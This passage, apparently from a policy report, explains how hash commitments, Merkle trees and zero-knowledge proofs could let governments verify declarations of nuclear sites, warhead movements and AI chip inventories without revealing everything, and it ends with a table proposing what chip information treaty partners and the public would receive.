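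The same method would work for a country with four chip sites, A to D. For each site, the national authority writes a record, such as "Site C: 60,000 chips live." It adds a long random number and runs the result through a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a string of fixed length. The same text always produces the same string, but changing one digit produces a completely different string. With a good hash function, nobody can work backward from the string to the text, or find two texts that produce the same string.

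The random number prevents guessing. Without it, a rival could try "60,000 chips live," then "60,001," and so on until the strings matched.

The authority now has four strings, hA to hD. It joins them in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the two results:

top string = H( H(hA, hB), H(hC, hD) )

Here H is the hash function. This arrangement is called a Merkle tree. The authority gives the other government only the top string, which reveals nothing about the sites but commits the authority to all four records.

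Before an inspection of Site C, the authority gives the inspectors the site's record and random number, together with hD and the combined string for A and B. The inspectors use these to recalculate the top string. If it matches the one they already have, the record must be the original. They can then count the chips at Site C without having learned anything about the other three sites.

Each record can also contain a second sealed message. The first might give a site's location and status, and the second its inventory, which the authority would not reveal until just before the visit. The other government can contribute a random number to each record. If that number is later found in the record, this proves that the authority wrote the record after receiving the number.

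An authority could still leave out a fifth site. Philippe and colleagues deal with this by dividing the map of North Korea into a grid of 151,200 points and giving each point a record in the tree. They expected only 100 to 200 real sites, so nearly all the records would list no site. If the United States suspected a particular place, it would name the coordinates and North Korea would have to open that record. Inspectors could later visit a listed site in the normal way, but if the record listed no site, North Korea would have to allow a special inspection. But each request would reveal to North Korea where American intelligence had been looking.

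The method is only as secure as the hash function. Researchers have created two different PDF files that produce the same string under SHA-1, an older hash function. A country able to do this with its declaration could prepare two versions and reveal whichever suited it. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several functions, so that a cheater would have to defeat all of them. A way to recover texts from their strings would be worse in one respect, because it could expose the contents of declarations that countries had already exchanged.

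### Sealing chip notifications

The North Korean plan assumed that weapons would stay where they were, but chips move every day. Philippe and colleagues allow for movement by having a country make a new commitment at regular intervals. Each commitment includes a hash of the previous one, so the country can't rewrite its history later.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) goes further and proposes that a country send a sealed record whenever it moves or repairs a warhead. Each record would come with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation showing that the record follows the agreed rules without revealing its contents. The proof could show, for instance, that a journey took no longer than allowed. If a blizzard delayed the train, the sender could not produce that proof and would have to open part of the record and explain the delay. At agreed intervals,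 the other country could choose records and ask to see certain details. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies showed a prototype to the State Department in 2023.

Opening one record can reveal part of another. Suppose Russia asks about a repair and learns that it took place in Texas. If the opened record also identifies the one before it, Russia can work out that the warhead was already in Texas as of that earlier record, because a repair doesn't change a warhead's location. A sealed record's timing can also reveal information. If satellite images show a convoy leaving a base just as the record arrives, analysts may guess that the two are connected.

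For chips, 20,000 sealed records arriving on April 8 would reveal the new cluster almost as clearly as an open notice. Operators could avoid this by sending one sealed list per site per day, even when nothing had changed. The top string of a Merkle tree has the same length whether the list contains one event or 20,000.

This would also stop companies from altering their records before inspectors asked for them, which they could otherwise do if they sent daily totals and kept the chip identifiers to themselves. In a tree with a million entries, opening one entry requires only about 20 extra strings, totaling less than a kilobyte. Inspectors who made the 300 random checks described earlier would see 0.03 percent of the database. They could choose the entries with a public random number generator, as UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) suggests for choosing which empty missile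 silos a country should display.

Sealed lists have two serious limitations. They give no warning, so if the operator had sealed its April 1 notice, the other government would not have known to send anyone to Hall 3. Also, a proof can show that records are consistent with the rules, but not that they are true. Perry and Zhukov argue that the United States and Russia have strong reasons to keep accurate records of their own warheads, because keeping a false second set could lead them to lose track of a weapon. A company that lost track of a few chips would face far less danger, so chip inspectors would need to rely more on physical checks.

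Governments could therefore leave the most urgent information open and seal the rest. One possible division is:

| Information | What the treaty partner gets | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Chips about to go live | Number, model and site, seven days ahead | Nothing at the time |
| Live, stored and unpowered chips | Totals for each site, daily | National totals, every six months |
| Shipments between countries | Full details, to both governments involved | Nothing |
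| Chip identifiers and rack positions | Sealed daily, opened for inspectors' samples | Nothing |
| Repairs by chip model | Sealed daily, with combined figures every six months | Nothing |
| Customers in large rentals | Name and parent company, before access begins | Nothing |

The treaty partner would still learn the size of Hall 3's cluster and the date it went live. A chip agreement has to reveal both facts to give the partner time to act on them.
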